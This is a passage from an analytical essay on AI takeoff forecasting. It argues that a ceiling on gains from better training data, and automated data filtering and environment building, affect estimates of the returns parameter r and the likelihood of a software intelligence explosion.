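| Third | 3.8 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |

Automation cuts the time better training data takes to deliver 90% of its remaining gain from 7.4 years to 11 months. After that, software improves at about a third of the pace a forecaster would expect if they treated better data as steady growth.

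The ceiling also affects r. Forecasters estimate r from past software growth, which includes gains from data. If data supplied 65% of the growth behind an r of 1.2, the remaining growth supports an r of only 0.42; if data supplied 40%, it supports 0.72. Any share above 17% would bring r below 1 once data stopped improving. Moving data researchers to other projects would give a one-time boost but would not restore the old r, which depends on how fast effort grows.

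This subtraction is rough, because Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate for computer vision and had already lowered r to allow for easy improvements running out. But they assume a single limit for all software, so r falls gradually. With the limit 11 OOMs away, r is still 1.04 after 1.5 OOMs of progress, but it would be about 0.4 if data supplied 1 OOM of that progress and then stopped improving.

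Estimates based on language models are no more settled. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill divide the growth in software efficiency by the growth in OpenAI's research staff and compute. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96 if software improves 3× a year. The same calculation gives 2.0 at Ho's later best guess of 10× a year, but if 65% of that growth comes from better data, removing that share lowers r to 0.7.

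Ho and Whitfill also consider what happens if AI labor grows but compute for experiments doesn't. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, which would cut the effective r to a third and put all their estimates of it below 1. A stronger compute bottleneck could prevent an explosion whatever the value of r. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion is possible only if labor can readily substitute for compute. According to Ho and Whitfill, that study's data suggest that it can, unless useful experiments must be close to frontier scale, in which case labor and compute are strong complements.

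Ho and Whitfill say that an intelligence explosion could look less likely if data turns out to explain most software progress. They also give a counterargument, that AI systems could improve data themselves by filtering it, checking it, or writing more varied problems.

### Could automated researchers speed up data progress?

In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, distinguishes data that experts write from better knowledge of which existing text to use. The improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb comes mostly from better knowledge of which text to use, so Greenblatt considers it closer to an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can study how to choose text with some chips and no human experts.

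Filtering training data seems easy to automate. An AI system can propose a filter, train small models on the filtered text and keep the filter if their scores improve. The Apple researchers found that the best share of text to keep rises with model size, so tests on small models can mislead. But if training compute stays fixed, researchers can correct each time for the same difference in scale between the small models and the full-size one.

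Greenblatt similarly says that training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use large amounts of AI labor to build them, not because they hired more experts. Greenblatt guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and doubts that AI research would have suffered much without the last two doublings of expert data.

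Patel objects that a small share of spending can still be essential. Oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Patel also thinks developers would have found it very hard to improve GPT-3.5's coding without human experts. Greenblatt expects current methods to do quite well with only a few experts. Comparing that approach with 2024 methods and many experts would settle the question, but nobody has published such a comparison.

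Redwood Research's post *Trust me bro just one more rl scale* describes how AI systems that build their own training environments could create a feedback loop like the one from automated research, but it says they would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. In the 2026 interview, Greenblatt says AI systems are pretty good at making environments when they know roughly what is needed.

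These arguments support a higher k, but they support a higher L only if many good filters and environments remain to be found. A reader replying to Ho's essay for Epoch AI argues that few may remain, because companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work before AI automates research. By then, people would already have made the easiest improvements.

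A ceiling on gains from data would greatly reduce the speedup Greenblatt expects. Greenblatt's median forecast is four or five years of AI progress in the year after full automation, and five years would require about eight years of algorithmic progress. At 3× a year, that is 3.8 OOMs, the steady figure in the table. If data can supply only 1 OOM, the total falls to 2.3 OOMs, or less than five years of progress at that rate. By Greenblatt's conversion, that is about three years of AI progress instead of five.

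### Data gains when compute stops growing

When compute is fixed, better data might have an advantage over better architecture because it may depend less on growing compute. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that scale-dependent gains from architecture would stop growing, so AI researchers would have to find new improvements that work at the existing scale. Ho suggests that building better training environments could conceivably be enough for an explosion, but adds that data improvements could depend on scale too. After weighing the evidence on software progress, Ho considers an explosion less likely overall.

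Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to calculate that software efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed scale came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

Software should improve more slowly when compute stops growing. Davidson and Houlden already allow for this by reducing r from 3 to 1.7, so halving their median again would count the same effect twice.

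The record of past progress also becomes less informative. If each scale of compute makes a different set of improvements available, the set at 10³² FLOP could be much richer or poorer than the set at 10²⁷. Forethought argues that this scale dependence could raise or lower estimates of future progress. In an explosion that began after another large increase in compute, AI might find many improvements that are unavailable today.

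Whether better data gains or loses value with scale probably depends on the type of data. Filtering seems to become less valuable, while training environments may become more valuable, because larger models succeed often enough at hard tasks for reinforcement learning to work. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. If so, progress from better environments would also slow somewhat when compute stopped growing.

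Generating data also takes compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute for this. If the number of chips is fixed, increasing that share leaves less compute for experiments and training.

### Can AI produce better data than people have?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and the things they have built. Filtering removes text far below this ceiling. Paying former investment bankers to build financial models, as OpenAI has reportedly done, produces data close to it. To exceed the ceiling, AI systems would have to create better examples than any they had seen.

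Forethought thinks AI systems can keep improving training data beyond the quality of human work, though with more difficulty. A system can spend a long time on a problem, then train its successor to reach the same answer faster. It can also set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Reinforcement learning on such problems already produces some data better than human work.

Current AI systems understand Transformers partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and a handful of papers won't be enough to teach it well to systems that need many examples. They would have to write a large and varied body of training material themselves.

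Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without changing r. Each step might take 50% longer, but if every step is slowed by the same proportion, progress that would have accelerated still accelerates. This amounts to lowering k and removing the ceiling. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. That is plausible for coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer no matter how hard it was to find. It is less certain for choosing research directions, where the evidence may come only after a large training run. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that an explosion will definitely be slower because AI systems need data to master the research process. Forethought notes that data is already near the human-quality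 ceiling in many areas, and that the effect is probably small if progress in those areas hasn't slowed. But the best evidence of continued progress comes from tasks that are easy to check.

The ceiling doesn't have to disappear for progress to accelerate, but it has to rise fast enough. Suppose each OOM of software progress lets AI systems make data worth another c OOMs. One OOM from better algorithms then leads to c from data, which leads to c² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − c). If r without data is 0.42, as in the example above, the combined value is:

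r = 0.42 / (1 − c)

Progress accelerates only if c is above 0.58. With a data share of 40%, r without data is 0.72 and c needs to exceed only 0.28. If c is zero, in both cases automation quickly uses up the remaining data gains and progress slows. A forecast of accelerating progress that relies on past data gains therefore depends mainly on the assumption that AI systems can keep raising the ceiling by producing data better than any now available.
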